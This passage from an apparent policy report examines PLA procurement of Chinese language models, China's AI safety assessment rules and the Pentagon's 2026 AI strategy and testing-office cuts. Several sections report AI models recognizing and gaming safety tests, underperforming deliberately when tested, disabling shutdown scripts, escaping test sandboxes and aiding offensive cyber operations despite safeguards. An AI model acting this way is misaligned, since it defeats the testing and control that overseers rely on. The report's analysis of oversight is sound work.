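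The figures are also aging. A report quoted by The Washington Times (2026) in June still gave the twelvefold figure for DeepSeek agents, although DeepSeek had released V4 by then. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier, but that finding does not show whether it resists hijacking better than earlier models.

CAISI also found censorship in the DeepSeek models. This makes them less reliable for military use, because analysts need to know what foreign governments really think. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* warns that models made to fit Communist Party ideology could make the PLA's intelligence analysis less objective. The PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, raised a related concern in June 2026, calling for action against models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, according to Liu's (2026) *China’s military warned against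 ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Commanders in a system that punishes bad news might not notice this fault for a long time.

### Qwen, Kimi and GLM

PLA notices named DeepSeek more often than any other model in 2025, when Reuters found only one tender that named Alibaba's Qwen. The PLA has since sought a wider range of models. The records behind the House report show that in January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that would support development with both Qwen and DeepSeek. The May request for an offline network listed DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax. A July 2 notice called for DeepSeek or Qwen to draft medical records and assist with clinical decisions. Interest in Zhipu's GLM models dates back to an October 2024 notice for a military office network.

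The evidence for Kimi is the weakest, because the May document only invited comments on a planned purchase. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions about Qwen.

Purchasing records probably understate the use of Qwen. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A contractor could deliver one of these under another name, and a buyer who does not know which model a product uses cannot look up that model's known weaknesses.

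The newer models are not clearly safer. CAISI completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and called its safeguards mixed because they allowed it to help an agent develop software exploits. The same month, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports scores of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. In a set of 41 exploit tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while leading American models did so in 20. Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (2026) reports that its safeguards also failed to stop it from assisting with offensive operations. A PLA unit using Kimi K3 in July 2026 could therefore have got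 help with such operations, but the model would not have been very good at them.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the low score. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about cyberattacks, so a model that learned mainly from Claude's answers would have seen few good examples. If so, an American company's safeguard limited a Chinese model it did not control. But the accusation is disputed, and Moonshot may have trained the model less on cyber tasks.

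Safety tests may also make these models look safer than they are. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, adapted one of Anthropic's tests for misbehavior and found that several Chinese frontier models recognized the test and changed their answers. MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026) reports a recognition rate of 60 percent for Kimi. American models also recognize tests and change their answers. This is a particular problem for armies, which can seldom test a system in a real war and have to rely on exercises that a model might recognize as exercises.

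## What the Chinese state requires developers to test and report

Before DeepSeek can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must assess the service and file the results with the government. China has regulated public AI services this way since August 2023. The assessment mainly covers what a chatbot may tell people. So far it has not included tests for catastrophic risks, such as AI escaping human control or helping someone build biological weapons. The requirement doesn't apply to systems that the public never uses, including those of the armed forces. PLA contractors can also install DeepSeek's models without the company's knowledge.

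### From assessment to incident

The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies issued together. One of them, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), regulates the internet and handles registration. Companies must assess and register any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. A national standard in force since November 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out what they should check. A launch goes roughly as follows:

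1. The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and again afterwards. It must drop any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
2. It puts test questions to the model and checks the answers for 31 types of risk, which range from banned political content and discrimination to unfair business conduct and unreliable answers. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31.
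3. It files the service with the regulator, along with the assessment report. It also has to keep records on its training data and a plan for monitoring the service.
4. After the launch it must remove illegal content, retrain the model to prevent more of it, and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can ask how the model works and what data it learned from. Regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation.

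The duty to submit the report appears in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the February 2024 technical document on which the standard builds (copy in AGORA). The standard is only "recommended", but its drafters meant it to support registration. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, argues that such standards become obligations in practice once regulators refer to them, but the translators at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology find it unclear how far the government can enforce the stricter demands while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

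The 90 percent mark is an average. If a company spread its questions evenly over the 31 types, its model could fail every question on three of them, or 9.7 percent of the test, and still reach the mark. An average may be good enough for rude or politically awkward answers, because one of them does limited harm. It would be a poor test of whether a model gives workable instructions for a nerve agent, because a single good answer could be enough to cause serious harm. Tech Jacks Solutions also describes a separate refusal test, in which the model must turn down at least 95 percent of 300 questions that it should not answer, which would still allow 15 failures.

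The main test applies to the model's raw output, before any outside filter is applied, which is stricter than testing the finished chatbot. The 2023 rules require services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", and a developer that trains a model to pass this test builds the censorship into the model. That is probably one reason why American testers found censorship in DeepSeek's downloadable models. The censorship also affects the military, because it makes the models worse at intelligence analysis.

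The results go to the regulator, and the rules don't require them to be shared further. The 2023 measures don't oblige a company to publish its assessment or warn other developers about a fault it has found, and they require inspectors to keep commercial and state secrets confidential. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the government's latest safety guidance, an industry alliance official said that industry groups could pass incident notices to customers and security companies. It is unclear how much of this they already do.

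The 2023 rules also contain little about accidents other than illegal content and misuse. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued emergency guidelines in September 2025 that fill part of this gap (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model. They advise providers to monitor model inputs and outputs automatically, and to prepare for the four phases in China's Emergency Response Law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 already listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

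In early 2026, Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because they were worried about data security. The agent had spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency team warned the public that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data, and the industry ministry's vulnerability database published its own alert. Officials acted quickly, and the public learned why. But they were mostly restricting the state's own offices and companies, which takes much less power than ordering a developer to withdraw a model.

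### Military and research exemptions

The 2023 rules do not mention the armed forces. Article 2 limits them to services for the public in mainland China, and exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A language model on a closed PLA network is not a public service, so the rules do not require anyone to register it. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, so any duty to test a model on those networks would have to come from the military.

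The exemption also matters for civilian safety, because a company can train a very capable model and use it internally for months, for example to speed up its own research, before it has to assess anything. The rules also apply only to services, and it is unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as one. Zhang and colleagues cite a *Science* article, co-written by people at DeepSeek and Alibaba, that describes exemptions for open-source AI as a main feature of the Chinese system.

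DeepSeek's chatbot is built on the same models that the company offers for download, so the content assessment probably covers much of what PLA contractors install. It doesn't cover the contractors' modifications or the use of a model to plan an attack.

### Catastrophic risk in official guidance

Since at least February 2024, Chinese officials have written about dangers much worse than illegal content. The table draws on Zhang and colleagues and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

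| Date | Document | Severe risks it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Technical document on safety requirements | Asks providers to pay attention to self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | AI that obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, and makes preventing loss of control a principle |
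| May 2026 | Joint guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control"; developers should be able to block improper behavior and recover from it |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Models that deceive testers, launch cyberattacks on their own or help to improve themselves |

A company can be asked to pay attention to a risk without having to pass a test for it. The 31 risk types in the 2025 standard concern content, fairness, rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding tests for catastrophic risk, which implies that the assessment does not already include them.

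TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is unusually specific about misbehaving models. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of a test environment into outside computers. TC260 faults closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them, and open models because users can strip the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. The PLA's use of DeepSeek's models raises the same problem as other open models. The committee still describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

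The framework is not binding. The law scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against (CCTV News, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Its designers want to combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, but testing capacity lags behind this goal. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical center, told CCTV News that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails.

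In July 2026 Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reports the announcement, notes that China has no national AI law yet. The State Council had already put AI legislation in its work plans for 2023 and 2024, so the only new part of the promise about the law is the faster pace. The life-cycle standards could matter more, because they could cover training and internal use as well as launch. It is not settled whether they will require tests for severe risks.

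Thirteen days later Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published the strongest warning so far, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). Its author, Qing Yuan, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warned that military AI command systems shorten the time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgment could quickly escalate a conflict.

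How much this changes is disputed. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet. But the essay may express only the journal's view, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The head of a laboratory might not think it applies to them. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the self-improvement that TC260 warned about in September.

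Some of the official alarm also serves as an argument against the United States. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and got into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on Qiushi's website about who is to blame if AI gets out of control, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) cited the incident as proof that America's market-led approach neglects safety. Qing Yuan likewise blames export controls and exclusive clubs of countries for the lack of cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The concern may still be sincere, because CAC-backed guidance had described loss of control for almost two years before the OpenAI incident could be used to criticize the United States.

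### What developers have promised and published

A frontier safety policy is a developer's written commitment to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to take specified measures when a model reaches a threshold. For example, a company might promise to guard a model's files more closely once the model could help a novice make a pathogen. These policies are voluntary in China.

In May 2024 twenty companies, including China's Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. By December 2025 none of the three Chinese companies had done so, and neither had five of the other 17 signatories. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any risk evaluation results.

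Chinese companies have been more willing to sign general promises. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024, pledging to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more joined an updated version in July 2025 that also covers misuse in "frontier fields". According to Zhang and colleagues, the commitments contain no thresholds, so it is hard to tell when a company has broken one. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills, but it has not published the results.

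The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the most developed Chinese framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets two kinds of limit for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more safeguards and oversight before work proceeds, and one that crosses a "red line" can face restrictions on its development or release. In biology, a model crosses one red line if it makes harmful agents easier to obtain and spread, and the framework prescribes testing with published benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory skills.

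The laboratory then applied its framework to recent frontier models. None crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Its methods resemble those that American and British evaluators use, but it cannot make other developers such as Alibaba or Moonshot run the tests or delay a release. The government's own research institutes have also begun to look at misuse. In November 2025 one of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen line and rated two as high risk. One of its measures was how often the models helped non-experts produce complete attack code.

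Comparisons between Chinese and American developers mostly favor the Americans. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) coded 44 policy and company documents line by line in their original languages. It found that American laboratories defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese ones acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically. The sample is old, from April 2024, and the only American companies in it were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had the most safety work to report.

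The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an *AI Safety Index* in December 2025. Independent experts graded eight developers in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The gap between the top three companies and the rest was clearer than the gap between the two countries. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, received a D, as did two American ones, Meta and xAI. Alibaba's cloud business received a D−.

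Such ratings also reward disclosure, so a developer that reports thoroughly to CAC but publishes nothing would look much like one that tests nothing. The gap in testing may therefore be smaller than the gap in published tests, though this applies less to catastrophic risks, which CAC's assessment doesn't cover. Published policies can also change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate.

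### A regulator that is also a military customer

The Chinese government both registers chatbots and buys AI for its military. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar whose work Zhang and colleagues cite, argues that Beijing's roles as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator conflict with one another and shape the rules it writes. A state with that much power over developers could require good tests from all of them, but it could also prefer that nobody learn how its military models can fail.

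The argument that state power could be useful rests on China's existing registration system. Regulators already require every public chatbot to pass an assessment with numerical pass marks before release, and they enforce this with the threat of suspension. Zhang and colleagues propose using the same system for severe risks, which would not require a new agency. A company would have to file a frontier safety policy with its other documents and run dangerous-capability tests, such as the Shanghai laboratory's, alongside the existing content tests. The proposal may also reach the committee through one of the paper's co-authors, Geng Hong of Fudan University, who appears to be the Hong Geng listed among the drafters of the 2025 standard.

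However, regulators have had years to act on catastrophic risks and have not done so. TC260 was writing about biological weapons and self-replication in February 2024, and the Shanghai tests have been available since July 2025. The known uses of state power concern content, data security and the state's own offices, as with OpenClaw. Beijing has not said that it has ever held back a frontier model because of a catastrophic risk. Its stated preference for innovation is enough to explain this inaction without any military motive.

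There is some evidence for secrecy as well. PLA systems fall outside the civilian assessment, DeepSeek's frontier tests remain unpublished, and the PLA's public requests for AI are no longer online. Civilian and military institutions also overlap. The organizations that drafted the 2025 standard include DeepSeek, Beihang University, which has patented a way to use DeepSeek in choosing targets for drone swarms, and iFlytek, whose former subsidiary sells to the PLA.

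These facts all have ordinary explanations, however. The exemption in Article 2 covers companies' internal research and university laboratories in the same sentence, which suggests that the drafters had industry in mind. Developers everywhere help write technical standards because they know the technology. Companies keep test results private for commercial reasons, and five non-Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had not published their promised safety policies either.

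The timing also counts against a military explanation for the lack of published safety work. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, nearly a year before a PLA unit first named DeepSeek in a purchasing notice. The gap between Chinese and American laboratories already existed, so the PLA's later demand for language models cannot have caused it, though older military ties could have played a part. That demand might still keep the gap open. Comparing Chinese developers that work for the PLA with those that don't could help test this, but the comparison is difficult because the PLA can use a model without dealing with its developer.

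Secrecy is easier to see after a failure. Qing Yuan complains that countries have no common rules for reporting flaws, and that in several incidents in 2026 the same defect in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries before anyone could contain it. China's domestic rules have a similar gap. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox during testing by the British government's AI Security Institute, whose researchers made the result public. A Chinese regulator that had found the same thing during registration would have had no duty to tell anyone, including the army units that were considering the company's models.

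## The Pentagon's AI strategy and the cuts to its testing office

Since 1983 an independent Pentagon office has overseen the testing of major American weapons under realistic combat conditions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 in May 2025. In January 2026 he ordered the armed forces to adopt commercial AI faster and to accept more risk in doing so. The two decisions don't clearly show that closer ties with AI companies weaken safety testing. The cuts came a few weeks before the Pentagon's first large contract for frontier models, and Hegseth justified them as a way to speed up weapons programs in general, so the contracts are unlikely to have caused them. But the cuts may limit how well the Pentagon can test the AI it now buys.

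### The January 2026 memoranda

On January 9, Hegseth signed the AI strategy, a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026). In it he called military AI a race that will last for the foreseeable future and ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each project has a single leader who must show progress every month, and its first users must demonstrate it within six months.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
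|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies compete to find new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster development and use of AI simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
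| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replacing static deterrence with what Hegseth calls "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Commercial models for about three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | A method for building and deploying agents that do office work |

Agents that help carry out strikes have the same six-month deadline as agents that do office work. Every service, combatant command and defense agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after the seven main ones. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) ranks these additional projects by speed and impact. It tracks how quickly the seven main projects deploy AI, and Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. He set no measure of errors or accidents, though "impact" could include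 them if the CDAO defines it that way. This makes delays worse for project leaders without adding any penalty for failure. Commanders also have little reason to hold back, because exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

In the memo's best-known sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, take the sentence as a preview of how the Pentagon will weigh speed against security. Hegseth did not define alignment, which in AI research means that a model does what its developers or operators intend. He could also have meant agreement among the Pentagon's offices. On either reading, he ranked speed above alignment for every use of AI. That ranking may be right for a system that shoots down drones during a war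 but wrong for one that picks targets in peacetime.

Hegseth ordered the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security authorizations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, along with other policies that slow experimentation and fielding. He could have meant removing whatever delays testing, or treating testing itself as one of the delays. A speech he gave three days later did not settle which he meant. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's account of the speech, quotes him as saying that barriers in these areas, including testing, now count as operational risks and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

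The memo lets a monthly Barrier Removal Board, set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Federal law requires operational tests of major weapons programs, so the board cannot waive those. But many of the rules on testing AI are the Pentagon's own. For example, a 2024 manual requires the government to test an AI model on data that the contractor did not use to train it, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper. The board could apparently waive that rule for any project. Hegseth did not require the board to consult the testing office or publish its waivers, so outsiders may never learn which tests it has dropped.

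He also told the CDAO to get the newest models to the forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Software needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network, and Courtney finds that this routinely takes three to six months or longer. The Pentagon will therefore miss the target unless it greatly speeds up its security reviews. A month also leaves little time for operational testing, unless the developer or a civilian agency has already done relevant tests. Quick updates may improve safety, since an old model may have faults that its maker has since fixed. But each update also makes earlier test results less informative, because the new version may behave differently.

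The memo also changes the Pentagon's ethical guidance. The department had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a "responsible AI" strategy in 2022. In his speech, Hegseth redefined responsible AI as objectively truthful systems used securely and within the law. The CDAO must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. The memo also requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", the demand at the center of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

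Two companion memoranda came out the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Holland & Knight. AFACPO's *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation, Data, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes both. One reorganizes the Pentagon's innovation offices into a single system that supports the program offices, which remain responsible for delivering equipment. The other splits Advana, the department's main data-analysis platform, into a War Data Platform, a financial management system and application services. Better access to data could help testers as well as developers, if testers get it too.

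### Commercial models for three million people

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, and Hegseth announced in January that xAI's Grok would join it. The department built the platform for all of its roughly three million personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The number who actually use it could be far lower. Hegseth wants the platform to offer models at every level of classification.

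Operational testing normally needs a task, a typical user and realistic conditions, but a chatbot for three million people has no single task. A clerk may use it to summarize travel rules, while an analyst may use the same model to summarize intercepted messages, where a mistake could get somebody killed. Testers would have to choose a few important uses to test.

Hegseth's answer is to give users AI and collect their feedback "within days not years". This should work well for faults that users can see, such as a translation that makes no sense, but it works badly for false statements that sound right, since users don't report errors they haven't noticed. PLA writers have raised the same worry about their own officers.

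### The independent testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) after scandals over poorly tested weapons. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in the Vietnam War, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The Senate backed the new office by 91 votes to 5, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of both armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

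The director has unusual independence. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must explain any removal to Congress. The director can also take concerns directly to the defense secretary without anyone's approval.

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth's order of May 27, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It allowed at most one senior executive and ended the work of contract staff within a week. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law does not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He named Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, acting director.

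Accounts of the cut differ because they start from different totals. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, and 46 after it. The total of 46 includes the senior executive separately, although the order included that person among the 30 remaining civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted only civilian positions and found 126 authorized, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By GAO's count, the order removed 76 percent of authorized civilian positions.

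Some of the positions came back. The table gives the figures by unit from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), with totals added.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
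| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89 instead of 126, probably because it leaves out units that the reorganization abolished. One of those units handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies (Military Times, 2026). Judging by their names, none of the surviving units seems as close to AI. The cyber unit recovered almost completely and could help test whether an enemy can hack or manipulate an AI system. Among the warfare units, land warfare recovered least.

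### What the auditors found

GAO documented several effects on the office's work. The remaining staff took on more programs, some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. Ending the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's test data, disrupted access to those data for about two months. The office also lost secure rooms that its staff need for classified programs and its senior deputies, whose rank had helped them deal on equal terms with the generals and admirals responsible for weapons.

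The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Short staffing was not the only reason, since some programs had finished testing, ended or merged, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee the others it removed. The drop overstates the loss of oversight because the office also combined some entries that it had been overseeing together. Even so, the list had about 2.1 programs for each authorized civilian position before the staffing cut and about 3.8 after the partial recovery.

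Only 15 of roughly 110 "middle tier" programs were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. The middle tier is a fast-track route that lets the services build prototypes and field equipment without the usual sequence of reviews. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use it to avoid the operational tests that the law requires for major programs. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programs, so it was already worried about them before the cuts. The gap in oversight is large, but it is unclear how much of it Hegseth created, because GAO's published findings don't give an earlier count and the law does not explicitly put the middle tier under the office's oversight.

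In the most serious warning, staff told GAO that losing colleagues and expertise raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify a case where this had happened. The staff had reasons to defend their office, but they were also best placed to see which work was no longer getting done.

The office's results don't show much damage so far. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Quade's staff judged 16 of 26 sets of tests adequate, a share similar to that of the previous nine years. They found 4 of 11 weapons (36 percent) operationally effective, compared with 53 percent over those nine years, but a result that low would occur by chance about one time in five. The effectiveness rate also reflects the quality of the weapons more than the quality of the oversight. The order took effect nearly eight months into the fiscal year, so it is too early to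 judge the order by these figures.

According to the report, the office did not have enough data from early testing and early fielding to judge fully whether 10 of the 28 systems it evaluated that year worked. It also listed the lack of operational testing before early fielding among the reasons for rating some tests inadequate. The Pentagon was therefore already giving soldiers some equipment before independent testers could assess it. The January 2026 strategy calls for more of this in AI.

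By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had taken all of the office's unclassified annual reports off its website. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth in August called this an attempt to avoid disclosure and asked him to restore the reports. The law they quote requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, which is a different duty from keeping old reports online. But outside researchers, smaller suppliers and the press had relied on the removed reports to learn which weapons had problems. Their removal is the clearest loss of information sharing among the changes at the office.

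### The case for cutting

The services have their own operational testers, but those testers answer to the same leaders who want the weapon, so a central office reviews their plans. Supporters of the cuts can point out that this adds a second layer of checking, and removing it would save time if the two layers found the same problems. Hegseth's internal review might show that much of the office's work was redundant, but by May 2026 the Pentagon had given auditors no analysis to justify the cuts and had missed a deadline that Congress set for a report on their effects. The later increase from 30 positions to 45 suggests that even the Pentagon found the original limit too low.

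The case for changing how the Pentagon tests is stronger. Finding a fault early is much cheaper than finding it after production starts. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy after finding that the rules for most weapons spending did not reflect good practice, such as involving testers early. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but had carried out none by August 2026, according to the congressional letter. Quade wants to merge contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to build diagnostics into software to reveal faults in use.

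Having fewer staff makes this kind of reform harder, however. Evaluators who join a program at the design stage spend years on it, instead of arriving for a final test. Those who combine data from several sources must also judge which contractors' tests are reliable. The annual report lists developmental tests without a realistic setting and unvalidated computer models among the weaknesses evaluators found in 2025. Merged testing would use both kinds of evidence more often.

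Delay can also do harm. In a November 2025 speech reported by Military Times, Hegseth said that the Pentagon would accept more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less in combat. He has a point, because soldiers under drone attack may prefer a jammer that works half the time to a better one that arrives next year. But they need to know that it works half the time. The office judged 47 percent of the weapons it could assess between 2016 and 2024 to be less than fully effective, so operational testing often uncovers serious problems. Commanders who know about these problems can plan around them. The Pentagon can field weapons early and still test them honestly, provided that enough testers remain.

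Hegseth did not single out testing for cuts. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the Pentagon cut its civilian workforce by about 10 percent in 2025, more than 78,000 people, without consistently analyzing the effects. The Pentagon has also acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review of redundancies. This supports the explanation that the testing office was cut to save money, although it lost three-quarters of its positions, a much larger share than average.

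None of GAO's main findings concern AI specifically. The testing office puts a program on its oversight list if it is very expensive, attracts high-level interest or provides a critical warfighting capability. A targeting system built on a frontier model might qualify under the last criterion, but a chatbot subscription probably would not. The effect of the cuts on AI therefore depends on how many AI tools the Pentagon treats as weapons programs.

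### Weapons standards and general-purpose models

Some critics think the Pentagon was already testing AI by the wrong standards before the cuts. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that engineers of weapons and nuclear plants work to stricter standards than AI companies do. In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers must then show that a particular system, in a particular setting, stays below that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry.

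Their example is the Safety Integrity Level, a scale for how often a system may fail when needed. At the lowest level it may fail between 1 and 10 times in 100, and at the highest between 1 and 10 times in 100,000. By the same reasoning as for the PLA's cameras, demonstrating the highest level takes about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. AI companies instead set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and use red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Khlaaf and Myers West object that such tests do not give an acceptable failure rate for any specific job. A high score on general puzzles is not evidence that a model can tell an ambulance from an armored vehicle.

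According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the Pentagon failed to apply military standards when it began working with foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. It had set up Task Force Lima to evaluate these models, and the task force tested their capabilities, as AI companies do. The Pentagon then replaced the task force with a unit for rapid experimentation and published few details about how it would test the models.

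This criticism is convincing for a model with one dangerous job, such as identifying targets, but less so for GenAI.mil, because a failure rate means little until someone specifies what counts as a failure. Capability tests also cover the danger that a working model will help the wrong person, which the older standards were not designed for. The Pentagon needs both kinds of test. Khlaaf and Myers West also overstate their case by treating one task force as representative of the whole Pentagon. The testing office's 2024 manual applies to AI-enabled systems, and Pentagon testers were developing "assurance cases", structured arguments that a system is trustworthy in specific conditions.

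These methods were still inconsistent in 2026. Courtney finds that each service decides for itself how much evidence an assurance case needs, including the sample sizes and the attacks a system must withstand. If the Air Force certifies an AI tool for monitoring aircraft engines, the Navy does not have to accept or even read the evidence before using it on ship turbines. This wastes effort and leaves developers unsure what standard to meet. A joint standard could make testing faster and more reliable, which would satisfy both Hegseth and his critics.

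### What Congress has required

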